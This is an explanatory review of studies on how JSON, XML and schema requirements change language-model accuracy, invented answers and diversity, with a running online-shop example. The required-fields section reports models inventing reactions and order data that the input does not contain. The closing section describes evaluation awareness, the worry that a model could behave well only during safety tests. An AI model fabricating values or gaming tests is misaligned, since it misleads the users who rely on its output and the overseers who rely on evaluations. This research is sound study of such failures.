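free-form − JSON = (free-form − detailed prose) + (detailed prose − JSON)

Of the 36.2 points Haiku 4.5 lost, 28.2 appeared only when the model had to put the content into JSON. For GPT-4o mini, the figure was 19.4 of 28.0 points. XML caused about the same loss. On easy school mathematics, where every model got at least 90% right in free form, none lost more than 4 points with JSON.

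Fan argues that tracking brackets, field order and quotation marks competes with solving the problem, so a format lowers accuracy only when a model has little capacity to spare. A statistical model of the results on the harder tasks supports this, since models with lower accuracy on the other hard tasks lost more from JSON. But free-form accuracy can't explain why Haiku 4.5's accuracy collapsed and Sonnet 4.6's didn't, because the two models were nearly equal on that measure. Fan points instead to how compactly they reason. On the 77 problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665.

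Sonnet's result is also less reliable than it appears in the table. In a later check, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% with the long schema, while its scores with the other prompts held steady. Fan attributes this to a change in how Anthropic was running the model. That may be right, but if the change lowered accuracy only with the long schema, the format still affected results for anyone using the model at the time.

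### Why two studies disagree about Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 scored no lower on competition mathematics when it had to answer in JSON, whereas Fan, who also used competition mathematics but under different conditions, found that it scored 36 points lower.

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500, of mixed difficulty | 100, at the hardest level |
| Free-form accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
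| Schema | Two fields | Long and nested |
| Token limit for the answer | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Change with requested JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

The difficulty of the problems can't be the main cause, because Haiku solved about 90% of them in both free-form tests. Fan also varied the schema and the token limit on the same 100 problems. With a two-field schema, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-form score of 86.0% in that round. With the long schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%. So the collapse required both a long schema and a low token limit.

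With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of Haiku's 100 answers hit the limit and 45 of those were wrong, which accounts for nearly all its wrong answers. The model had run out of tokens before reaching the schema's final field, so these errors don't necessarily reflect bad reasoning. After Fan raised the limit, a gap of 4.7 points remained, or about five problems. JSON may not have caused even that gap, since Haiku had scored 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt.

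None of GPT-4o mini's answers hit the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens only moved its accuracy from 34% to 36%, so the limit was not the main cause of its loss. Its accuracy fell as the schema grew, from 58% with two fields to 47% with a list of steps and 36% with the full form. Fan's explanation remains plausible for this model, which was already weak on these problems. The full form has more words, fields and nesting, so the test can't identify which of these lowered accuracy.

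Developers can check for cut-off answers before they blame the format. Anthropic says that the output limit on current Claude models covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, and advises leaving room for both. A limit that was more than enough for two lines of JSON could be too low for a model that reasons at length first.

### Reasoning first and formatting later

If a model loses accuracy because it reasons and formats at the same time, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tested a two-pass method in which the model first answers with no mention of a format, then gets a second request to put that answer into the required structure. Tam and colleagues had tried this in 2024 and found that accuracy was almost the same as with free-form answers.

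In the newer study, two passes did significantly better than one in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Both used the same schema, so this is good evidence that the separation itself helps. The method takes two calls and roughly doubles the tokens. It would be wasteful for sorting the shop's emails into categories, but could be worthwhile if a small open-weight model had to work out a complicated refund and return the amount in JSON.

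Hidden reasoning also separates the two stages, within a single call. Switching it on raised scores in 43 of the 72 comparisons and lowered them in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Some of that gain is unrelated to formats, since hidden reasoning usually improves free-form answers to mathematics problems too. When both formatted and free-form answers had hidden reasoning, which is the fairer comparison, the formatted answers scored at most about 3 points lower on any task, averaged over formats. The models hardly mentioned the format in their hidden reasoning, so they seem to have solved the problem before formatting the answer.

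Combining the two methods produced formatted answers that were up to 15 points more accurate than free-form ones, even though copying a finished answer into a template shouldn't improve it. The token limit may explain this gain too. Olmo 3 7B got 43% of the science questions right in free form without hidden reasoning but only 32% with it, possibly because the reasoning used up the 8,192 tokens before the model could answer. A second request would have given it another chance to finish.

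Fan tested a single-call version that told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then rewrite the solution as JSON. Haiku 4.5 scored 82%, compared with 54% when it filled in the long schema directly and 89% in free form. GPT-4o mini scored 57%, compared with 37% and 60%. Fan attributes the recovery to delaying the formatting, but the new prompt also asked for much shorter JSON, with a restatement, a list of steps and the answer. Haiku had scored 86% when filling in a schema of about that size directly, so the shorter schema could explain its entire recovery. GPT-4o mini had scored only 47% with that schema, so formatting last probably did help it.

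The most damaging requirement was one that left no room for working. Fan compared several ways of getting structured answers from GPT-4o mini on the same 100 problems:

| Requirement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free-form answer | 60% |
| JSON mode (any valid JSON) | 51% |
| Long schema in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced function call | 10% |

When Fan forced the model to call a function, it wrote the arguments without any working first. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it did so in only 8 of 100 answers and scored 57%. GPT-4o, given the same choice, wrote some text and also called the function in 70 of 100 answers. It also scored 57%, about the same as in free form, so calling a function didn't lower GPT-4o's score when it could write first. Models are less likely to skip the working in this way on Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't accept forced tool calls.

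### Writing inside a format

In their writing test, Lee and colleagues had five models produce LaTeX documents and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Quality scores fell by 5 to 16 points out of 100. To check whether the markup had lowered the scores, the researchers removed it and had the bare text judged as well. Scores still fell by 4 to 16 points, which suggests that the writing itself was worse.

When models wrote freely and then converted the draft, the loss fell to between 0.5 and 7 points. Hidden reasoning had helped a great deal with mathematics, but it didn't close the gap here, and GPT-5 nano's loss grew from 4.8 points to 7.9. Writing a full draft first helped more, perhaps because a model can settle on a number before it starts the visible answer but may still have to compose most of its sentences while writing the LaTeX.

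LaTeX is a demanding format, with a preamble, nested commands and special characters. These results are a reason to draft a report before converting it to LaTeX, but they don't show that the shop's replies to customers would get worse if the model wrote them in a single JSON text field.

### How much of the loss remains in stronger models

Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano showed little or no average loss when Lee and colleagues only requested a format. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points with JSON. The researchers read a sample of the puzzles that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok had solved only with a format, and found that most of the free-form failures were genuine reasoning errors. A separate field for reasoning may have led the models to work through the clues more carefully. The companies don't publish how they train these models, so outsiders can't tell whether practice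 with structured output or greater ability explains why they lost so little.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found GPT-4o similarly resistant to format effects. They compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight reasoning datasets, and varied the role in the system prompt to separate the effects of the format from those of the instructions. For each format, they ran a paired test under every version of the system prompt and combined the p-values. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

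The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of dataset and format, each counted at two significance thresholds. The format had a significant effect in two pairs at the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce an average of 1.2, and in three at the 10% threshold, where chance would produce an average of 2.4. In the two pairs that were significant at 5%, JSON lowered the score on tracking objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised the score on last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%.

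The study found almost no sign of a format effect in GPT-4o, but it could have missed a moderate one. On questions about running computer systems, accuracy was 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, and even that difference wasn't significant. The study also used only two fields, for reasoning and answer. Fan likewise found that GPT-4o lost nothing with a two-field schema on the hard mathematics problems, but it lost 14 points with the long schema.

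Yuan and colleagues found that format consistently had no effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Smaller models were affected in 7 of 24 scenarios, more often than GPT-4o. Extracting facts from text may be more sensitive to format than reasoning is. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) reports that changing only the output format shifted extraction scores by more than 40% in some cases, and that no single format was best in every case.

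Fan argues that strong models seem unharmed by required formats only because most tests are too easy for them. The evidence is a test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model solved 128 in free form and 121 in JSON. In JSON it missed ten problems that it had solved in free form, and solved three that it had missed. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 9% of the time, so the drop wasn't statistically significant. On the 198 science questions it lost 4 points, which also wasn't significant.

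Pooling the two sets gives a p-value of 0.024, but this was an exploratory analysis done after the results were in. Adding a third, much harder set of questions, on which the model lost 41 correct answers and gained 40, raises the p-value to 0.17. With hidden reasoning switched on, the loss on AIME shrank from seven problems to three. A small loss of accuracy on very hard problems is therefore plausible for Opus 4.7, but Fan hasn't established it.

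None of these accuracy tests included a Claude 5 or GPT-6 model. Anthropic lists "JSON output on reasoning tasks" among the topics on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5, and "JSON output with your own tools" among those on which Claude Haiku 5.5 differs from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic doesn't say in the list which model does better, but these differences are a good reason to retest structured output after switching models. Hidden reasoning may not always give a model room to work outside the required format, because many current Claude models skip it on easier questions and could also skip it on a problem that only looks easy.

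*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) examined a different harm, loss of variety, and included the newer models Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6. The models answered 31 requests that each had many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree", first in plain text and then in JSON. When told only to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

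Parikh measured how unusual each model's answers were using surprisal, defined as −log₂ p, where p is the share of the other models' answers that match. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, roughly equivalent to a typical answer going from matching 29% of the others to matching 33%. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly individually, all towards the common answer, and Sonnet 5 barely changed. Format could still completely change a particular choice. For example, Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a color in all 20 JSON runs but in none of the 20 plain-text runs.

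This wouldn't affect the shop's email categories, but it could matter if the shop asked for product names or advertising ideas. Turning off enforcement wouldn't bring back the variety, because asking for JSON narrowed the answers almost as much as enforcing the schema did. The shop could collect the ideas in plain text and convert them to JSON afterwards.

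## Experiments on schemas as hidden instructions

Developers write an output schema for the program that will read the answer, but the model usually reads it too and can treat any part of it as an instruction. Suppose the online shop expands its schema:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "reason": {"type": "string"},
   "category": {"type": "string",
     "enum": ["billing", "delivery", "returns", "other"],
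     "description": "Choose billing if the customer wants money back."},
   "order_number": {"type": "string"}},
 "required": ["reason", "category", "order_number"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

Only the schema description, the free text defining what belongs in "category", looks like an instruction. It determines how to classify the customer who complained about both a late parcel and a charge. But the field name "reason" also prompts the model to explain its choice, and the field order puts that explanation before the category. The allowed values and required fields limit what the model can write.

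Companies also put rules in descriptions. In a sample schema for books, Anthropic uses the description of an author's year of death to tell the model to write "present" if the author is living.

### The same definitions in different places

*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) started from a model that kept putting short keyword inputs in a category meant for full questions. Rewriting the definition in the schema didn't help, but moving the same text to the system prompt did.

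To test this, Lin wrote 48 short workplace messages, 12 in each of four categories: a conclusion followed by a reason, a reason followed by a conclusion, a conclusion alone, and a reason with the conclusion left unstated. "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load" belongs to the first category. Lin gave the categories invented names, such as "tomil" and "varek", so that models couldn't guess the categories' meanings from the names.

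Lin put the same definitions in the schema descriptions, the system prompt or the user's message. Lin tested six models, four of them both with and without hidden reasoning, for a total of ten configurations. Each configuration classified all the messages five times. The table gives average accuracy in percent for this test and two further experiments, one with wrong definitions in the schema and one with an added reasoning field.

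| Configuration | Schema | System prompt | User's message | Correct system prompt, wrong schema | Schema with reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 74.6 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
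| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 81.7 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 93.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning | 97.9 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 94.2 | – |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 11 to 13 points higher when the definitions were in the system prompt rather than the schema. For the other eight configurations, the difference was less than 2 points.

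A gap of 12.5 points on 48 messages is a difference of six messages, the fewest that could pass the paired test. GPT-5.4's gap is slightly smaller. Lin's error bars of about 1 point cover only repeated runs on the same messages. Some of the gap may also come from layout rather than location. When Lin kept the definitions in the system prompt but wrote them as a block of JSON, GPT-5.4 scored 78.8%, about the same as with the schema, and GPT-4.1 scored 82.9%. For these two models, layout could explain half or more of the apparent effect of placement, although Lin treats it as a minor factor.

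With no definitions, nine configurations scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 46%. Lin attributes this to GPT-4.1 using only two of the four names, but guessing between two names would still give 25%. In the run Lin examined, GPT-4.1 got 21 of the 24 messages in those two categories right, so it was telling the two categories apart and probably matched them to the right names by luck.

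### When the prompt and the schema disagree

Lin then kept the correct definitions in the system prompt but gave each category another category's definition in the schema. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below chance, so the model was mostly following the schema and not just confused. GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%, a drop of about 13 messages, which is too many to be noise. Sonnet 4.6 lost 18 to 20 points.

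GPT-4.1 lost only 3 points, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning gained 2.5. These two configurations had also made less use of definitions in the schema, which suggests that schema descriptions influence them less. Testing placement alone is not enough, because GPT-5.5 scored 100% with the definitions in either place but still followed the wrong schema about a quarter of the time.

Lin counts the system prompt as correct, but a model can't easily tell which of two well-written definitions is out of date. The shop could create the same problem by changing its refund rule in the system prompt and forgetting to update the description in the schema. Lin recommends keeping each definition in one place and generating any copies from it. Lin chose four swapped descriptions as the most extreme disagreement, so a single outdated one would probably do less damage.

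The study has one author, one task and 48 messages. Many other tasks that Lin considered were too easy to show any effect of placement, because the models could infer the categories. Further tests with several fields showed no reliable effect in either direction. The conflict results are good evidence that models act on schema descriptions, but the study doesn't show where the definitions for another task should go.

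### Field names

Field names can influence the answer because the model's output includes each name just before its value. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) asked seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters to answer school mathematics problems in JSON. The software enforced a reasoning field followed by an answer field. Le named the reasoning field either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

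Changing the name only in the software, while the prompt still called the field "steps", raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 89% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60% to 48%. The software was forcing the models to write a name that wasn't in the prompt. Llama scored 68% when the prompt and the software both used the long name, so its loss probably came from the mismatch. Six of the seven models did 3 to 14 points better with the long name in both places than with "steps" in both, and the other did 2 points worse.

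Most of the effects on a harder set of problems were too small to distinguish from chance. On the school problems, the long enforced name alone raised the score of a reasoning model based on Qwen by 6 points at a sampling temperature of zero, but lowered it by 13 points at 0.8.

### Reasons before the answer

A model that writes from left to right can use only what it has already written. The shop could put the same two fields in either order:

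```
Answer first:
{"category": "delivery",
 "reason": "The parcel came two weeks late."}

Reasons first:
{"reason": "The parcel was late, but the customer wants a fee back.",
 "category": "billing"}
```

In the first version, the model has to choose a category before it has written anything about the email. Whatever it writes next can justify the choice but can't change it. In terms of probabilities, the two versions are

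answer first: p(answer | email) · p(reason | email, answer)  
reasons first: p(reason | email) · p(answer | email, reason)

If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, any pair of answer and reason would have the same probability whichever came first. Order matters because the model may need to write out its working to find the right answer. It should matter less when the model does hidden reasoning before writing either field.

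*Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse* (Castillo, 2024) tested this on GPT-4o with reasoning puzzles, changing only the order of the two fields. Over three runs, accuracy was 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The paired difference was statistically significant, but the model is old and the question set was small.

The reasoning field in Lin's table also came before the label. Adding it raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in the five configurations that had room to improve. In every case, accuracy was higher than with the definitions in the system prompt and no reasoning field. Lin didn't test the same field after the label, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the order. Lin also didn't combine the field with definitions in the system prompt, which might have worked just as well.

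Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points even with hidden reasoning switched on. Lin takes this as evidence that the field has an effect that extra reasoning doesn't. But switching on hidden reasoning had barely changed Sonnet's score, so the model may have done little of it on such short messages.

A required reasoning field can also stop a model from answering without reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 16% of Olmo 3.1 32B's free-form answers to logic puzzles were such guesses, and the structured format prevented them. Free-form answers from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast often opened with a table that the models filled in before working through the clues, so they committed to answers too early, much as they would with an answer-first schema.

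Putting the reasons first doesn't always help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had two models grade other models' answers, then used the grades for training. Training on grades that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons, although many of the differences were small. The advantage was largest when the grader had 3 billion parameters. They suggest that a weak model may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 gave dialogues an average score of 5.34 with reasons first and 3.26 with the score first. This shows that order can change a judgment, but it doesn't show which judgment is better.

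Developers also need to check that the software keeps their fields in order. OpenAI's launch example put "steps" before "final_answer", and a post in the forum thread *Structured output JSON reorder in playground* quotes the company's documentation as saying outputs follow the order in the schema. In another thread, *API Chat Completions issue*, a user reports that GPT-5.5 returned fields in the wrong order through one of OpenAI's interfaces. Castillo's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* traced a drop in Gemini's accuracy to alphabetical sorting, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Developers in *Output order in structured outputs* got around alphabetical sorting with field names like "a_reasoning".

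Enforcing a fixed field order can make diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, less accurate. *DConstrain* reports that one such model, DiffusionGemma, got 37% of function calls right when the software enforced the schema's field order and 82% when it allowed any order.

### Required fields with nothing to put in them

A valid answer isn't always a correct one. The customer who wants the express fee back didn't give an order number, so the shop could get any of these:

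| Value of "order_number" | Valid if the field must be text | Valid if null is also allowed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "48213" | yes | yes | no |
| "not given" | yes | yes | yes, but software may search for an order with that name |
| null | no | yes | yes |

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do in this position. The inputs included social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies, and the models had to describe how people had reacted. The models answered in free text, in JSON that allowed null or "insufficient_evidence", or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

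| Model | Free text | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent a reaction. GPT-5.5's results strongly support this, but the open models and Sonnet 4.6 usually invented one in free text too. Haiku invented nothing in the last condition because it refused to fill in the form all 40 times. Opus refused 39 out of 53 times. These refusals were honest, but the shop's software couldn't read them because they were in ordinary prose.

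The type of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, it chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list all 20 times. It never invented a quotation for the text field, and wrote instead that no quote was available. It might therefore report that an order number is missing, but a true-or-false field such as "refund_requested" gives it no way to mark the answer as unknown.

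Allowing null or "unknown" helped GPT-5.5 but did little for most of the open models. Barali and Paudel (2026) found a much larger benefit in *Padding to k*. They asked eight open models to list items, such as the requests in an email, from 105 documents that contained none. The models listed at least one item in 35% of answers with no minimum, 82% when the software enforced a minimum of one, and 30% when they could also write "N/A". The prompt told the models to use "N/A" if the information was unavailable, which may explain the larger benefit, though the tasks also differed.

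The option worked less well when the software required three or five items and the document had fewer. In those cases, it reduced the share of lists with too many items from 90% to 51%. A minimum stated in the schema had an effect even when the software didn't enforce it. When asked for at least three requests from an email that contained one, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, the sentence after it and "Thanks, Alan".

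Among the answers that Qwen3.5-9B had to redo, sending the short list back with the validation error raised the share with too many items from 10% to 69%. An automatic retry could likewise turn the shop's null into an invented number.

The shop should therefore allow null and add a description such as "Null if the email gives no order number." The developer may have to change the schema by hand, because Anthropic's Java library marks every field as required even if the developer has set it as optional. The shop can also check that the number occurs in the email. *Prober.ai* (2026), a writing tutor, lets the model return null instead of a quotation and drops any quotation that isn't in the student's essay. But such a check would miss a phone number copied from the email into the order field. It would also miss nearly half of the extra items in Barali and Paudel's experiment with a stated minimum,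 because the models had copied real text that didn't answer the question.

Two benchmarks named *ExtractBench* give credit for correctly leaving a field blank. The first *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes omitting a value that exists from inventing one that doesn't. The later *ExtractBench* (2026), for business documents, counts null as correct when the document leaves the field blank. If a model misses an order number, the shop spends a few minutes searching for it, but an invented number could lead to a refund on someone else's order.

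### Valid answers that are wrong, and the reverse

A model's answer can match a schema and still be wrong, even when the model has all the information it needs. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) gave four open models 300 restaurant orders. With the schema enforced, every answer was valid, but the share of correct orders ranged from 2% for the smallest model to 81% for the best. The scoring counted even a missing default size as an error. Asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", one model ordered two with avocado. Enforcing the schema changed the share of correct orders by less than 5 percentage points for every model, so a restaurant would still need to check each order against its menu and the customer's allergies.

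An answer can also be faithful to the source but invalid. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026), a schema required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter. For an entity named after a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", which the validator rejected. The model could have written "building_888_7th_avenue", but the task included no rule for naming such a place. When Verma allowed identifiers to start with a digit in a small follow-up, these errors disappeared.

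## What prompt conventions suggest about training data

Experiments can show that a model reacts to tags, capitals or schemas, but not where it learned to do so. Companies keep most of their training data private, so outsiders have to infer the source from the models' behavior and from what the companies disclose. A learned habit could come from any of three sources, each of which should leave different signs:

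| Source | What the model learns from | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, books and code | Base models have the habit, and so do most companies' models |
| Instruction data | Formatted dialogues that the company writes or collects | The habit appears or grows after instruction training and differs by company |
| Reinforcement learning on tool calls and schemas | Rewards for output that a program accepts | The habit is strongest in the exact formats the company rewards |

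These signs can mislead. Models from different companies could share a habit because the companies use similar instruction data. A convention may also work without special training, since tags around an email would help any reader see where it ends.

Later training can make a model depend on a format. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, share their pre-training but need different chat markers. *Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, reports a similar dependence. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose among five actions, then tested it on 11 cases. The model got none right with a generic prompt and eight with the exact prompt used in the app.

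A split of eight to none is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.008), but much of the fall came from answers outside the five permitted actions, such as "rollback". Two other versions of the model also did badly with the generic prompt. The fine-tuned version had the largest swing, which is reasonable but limited evidence that fine-tuning increased dependence on the prompt.

### XML tags and Claude

The inference about tags has the best support because Anthropic has described the training itself. An older version of Anthropic's *Use XML tags* says Claude is particularly familiar with tagged prompts because it "was exposed to such prompts during training". *Anthropic's Prompt Engineering Interactive Tutorial* (Willison, 2024) quotes a stronger statement from the company's course, that Claude was "trained specifically to recognize XML tags as a prompt organizing mechanism".

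Anthropic added that developers could choose their own tag names, so "doc" works as well as "document", except in function calling, which needed specific names. This suggests that Claude learned from prompts with many different tags and from a fixed format for tool calls. Anthropic didn't say at which stage of training this happened. Pre-training would also have included many tags, since HTML, the code of web pages, uses the same angle brackets.

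Anthropic's later statements claim less. A later version of *Use XML tags* says there are no "best" tags that Claude "has been trained with in particular". In September 2025, *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommended either XML tags or Markdown headers, and added that exact formatting was "likely becoming less important" as models improve. Anthropic's current guide still recommends tags, on the grounds that they reduce misinterpretation, but its section on them doesn't mention training.

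The omission is poor evidence that Anthropic stopped training on tags. The company may have decided that developers didn't need the explanation, or newer models may work well with any clear layout.

Training on tags also doesn't prove that they work better than other layouts. Anthropic's own demonstrations don't isolate the effect of tags. In one, the untagged prompt is a request for an analysis of a software contract, with findings and recommendations. The tagged prompt also identifies the customer, lists five numbered steps, and includes explicit requests for a comparison with the standard contract and for "actionable" recommendations. Anthropic describes the answer to the tagged prompt as one that a legal team can act on, but the extra instructions could explain that.

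A better test would give Claude and another company's model the same prompt in three versions, one with tags, one with Markdown headings and one with plain labels. If tags helped Claude much more than the other model, Claude's training would be a likely reason.

### Capitals

Dillitzer and colleagues say models learn during pre-training to pay more attention to capitalised words. They found the effect in every text model they tested that doesn't reason before answering, across several companies and tokenizers. The explanation is plausible because people capitalise warnings and contract terms, and learning that such words matter would help a model predict text.

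However, all 13 models in the study had already had instruction or reasoning training. The companies' instruction data could contain capitalised rules as well, so the agreement between models doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

The results also fit the simpler explanation that models react to unusual spellings. Alternating case drew even more attention than capitals in Qwen2.5-7B, yet people rarely write "cOrReCt" to stress a word. The study is therefore good evidence that many models are sensitive to letter case, but only weak evidence that they learned this from how people emphasize words.

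Base versions of several of these models are public, so researchers could run the same texts through a model before and after instruction training. If the effect were equally strong in both, pre-training would be enough to produce it. If it appeared only afterwards, later training would have to be the cause.

Researchers would still need to separate emphasis from rarity, perhaps by comparing "MUST" with an equally rare spelling that nobody uses for emphasis. To test how capitals affect a base model's predictions, they could also give it a story that opens with a notice reading "Visitors MUST sign in" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the visitors signing in than it would with "must". This would be closer to what developers care about than attention is, because it concerns whether people follow the rule.

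### The gap between open and closed models

Lee and colleagues conclude that the format tax isn't inherent to structured output, because three recent closed models showed little or no average loss when asked for a format. They call the tax a gap that open-weight models have yet to close. The two groups of models differ in ability, age and probably size, so this result isn't enough to show that the closed models had better training in structured output.

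Among the ten models, the effect of asking for a format was more closely related to ability than to whether the weights were open or closed. The four models with free-form accuracy above 70% changed by between −0.9 and +2.5 points, while the other six lost between 3.4 and 6.6. The stronger group includes an open model, Olmo 3.1 32B, and the weaker group includes a closed one, GPT-5 nano. With only ten models, it is easy to find a dividing line after seeing the results, so this doesn't establish that ability explains the difference, but it does show that the comparison can't identify training as the cause.

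GPT-5.4 nano's performance collapsed with enforced XML but not with enforced JSON. This is better evidence for an effect of training, because general ability doesn't explain the difference. However, it comes from only one model, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the relevant data.

Training may also cause part of the harm from enforced structure, since Schall and de Melo found it mainly in instruction-tuned models. If ordinary instruction training teaches a model to reason in free prose, practice with schemas may only repair a weakness that the earlier training caused. Researchers could check by training one copy of an open model on structured answers and another on the same answers in prose, then comparing how much enforced structure lowers each copy's performance on new problems.

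### Prompts written by models

Models may write old-fashioned prompts, with expert roles, capitals and long rule lists, because their training text describes earlier models. This is plausible because prompting advice changes quickly, but it is untested. The available comparisons of model-written and human-written instructions measure whether the instructions help, not how many roles or capitals they contain.

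Several of these comparisons use skill files. In *SkillsBench* (2026), an agent writes a skill file in one session, and a fresh agent uses the file without seeing the writer's reasoning. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) compares self-written and human-curated files on financial tasks, with 5,280 evaluations in each condition. *Skill∞* (2026) uses the SkillsBench tasks to test a method that improves skill files automatically.

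| Study | No skill file | Written by the model | Curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillsBench*, change in points | – | −8.1 to −11.5 | +18.2 to +24.8 |
| *Knowledge or Calculator?*, mean score | 0.366 | 0.371 | 0.528 |
| *Skill∞*, pass rate | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% |

The files written by models were clearly worse, but old prompting habits may not be the reason. In the financial study, curated files raised the score by 0.278 in portfolio construction, where they included validated programs for the calculations, and by only 0.054 in fundamental analysis. A working program helps whatever the style of the text around it. In *Skill∞*, the automatically improved files reached 60.7%, slightly above the curated ones, so automated methods can produce good instructions when they go beyond a first draft.

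The trial of context files by Gloaguen and colleagues shows how a model's habit can come from the request instead of the training data. Most of the model-drafted files contained a project overview, but the built-in commands in Codex and Qwen Code explicitly ask for one, and Claude Code's command asks for a high-level version. Eight of the 12 developer-written files also had an overview.

The same researchers gave two weaker agents files written by stronger models. Success rates rose by 2% on one set of tasks and fell by 3% on the other, compared with the weaker agents' own files. If newer training data were enough to make a model write better instructions, one might expect a clearer gain, although the strong and weak models weren't far apart in age.

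*PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested a different skill, dividing information among several agents. It gave 33 commercial models 110 scenarios and asked them to write each agent a prompt containing only what that agent needed. The models included irrelevant details, left out shared information and sometimes put instructions where the agent couldn't see them. These faults are serious, but they concern the prompts' content.

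Caulfield reports in *I Finally Understand Why LLMs Suck at Writing Prompts* that models specify too much in prompts. He wanted to find films that resemble the work of particular directors. For Chris Columbus, who directed *Home Alone*, Claude wrote a description that included "warm, sentimental mainstream family entertainment", and the resulting search tagged about one film in ten. When Caulfield had Claude check the tagged films with a simpler question, it found no defensible resemblance for two out of three.

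He suggests that models write the detailed working notes they would use themselves instead of the broad statement of the goal that the user needs. A model can abandon its own notes when they prove wrong, but it treats the same details in a prompt as requirements. This would explain long rule lists without referring to outdated training text. But it is one person's account of his own project, and he doesn't test the mechanism.

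Willison (2025) had doubted that language models could write good prompts because their training data had too few examples to learn from. By September 2025, he found leading models competent at it. He offers what he calls a hunch that they had seen more good examples and had been trained for the task.

To test the claim, researchers could ask models with different training cutoffs to write prompts for the same tasks, then count the roles, capitals and rules in them. They would also need prompts that people wrote for those tasks in the same years, because capitals are still common in current prompts. They could give a second group of models an up-to-date guide first. If those models dropped the old features and their prompts got better results, outdated knowledge would be a good explanation. If they kept writing long lists of requirements, Caulfield's explanation would look better.

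### Whether a rigid format looks like a test

The online shop's request to choose one of four categories resembles a multiple-choice exam question. Training data contains many such questions, so models might treat a rigid format as a sign of a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness", and they worry that a model with this ability could behave well only during safety tests.

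In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to label prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and the models more often mentioned a known benchmark or the purpose of the question. A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its label, but editing test-like features out of prompts also changed the label in 48% of cases on average. The researchers asked about testing directly, so the result doesn't show that the models would consider whether a prompt was a test without being asked.

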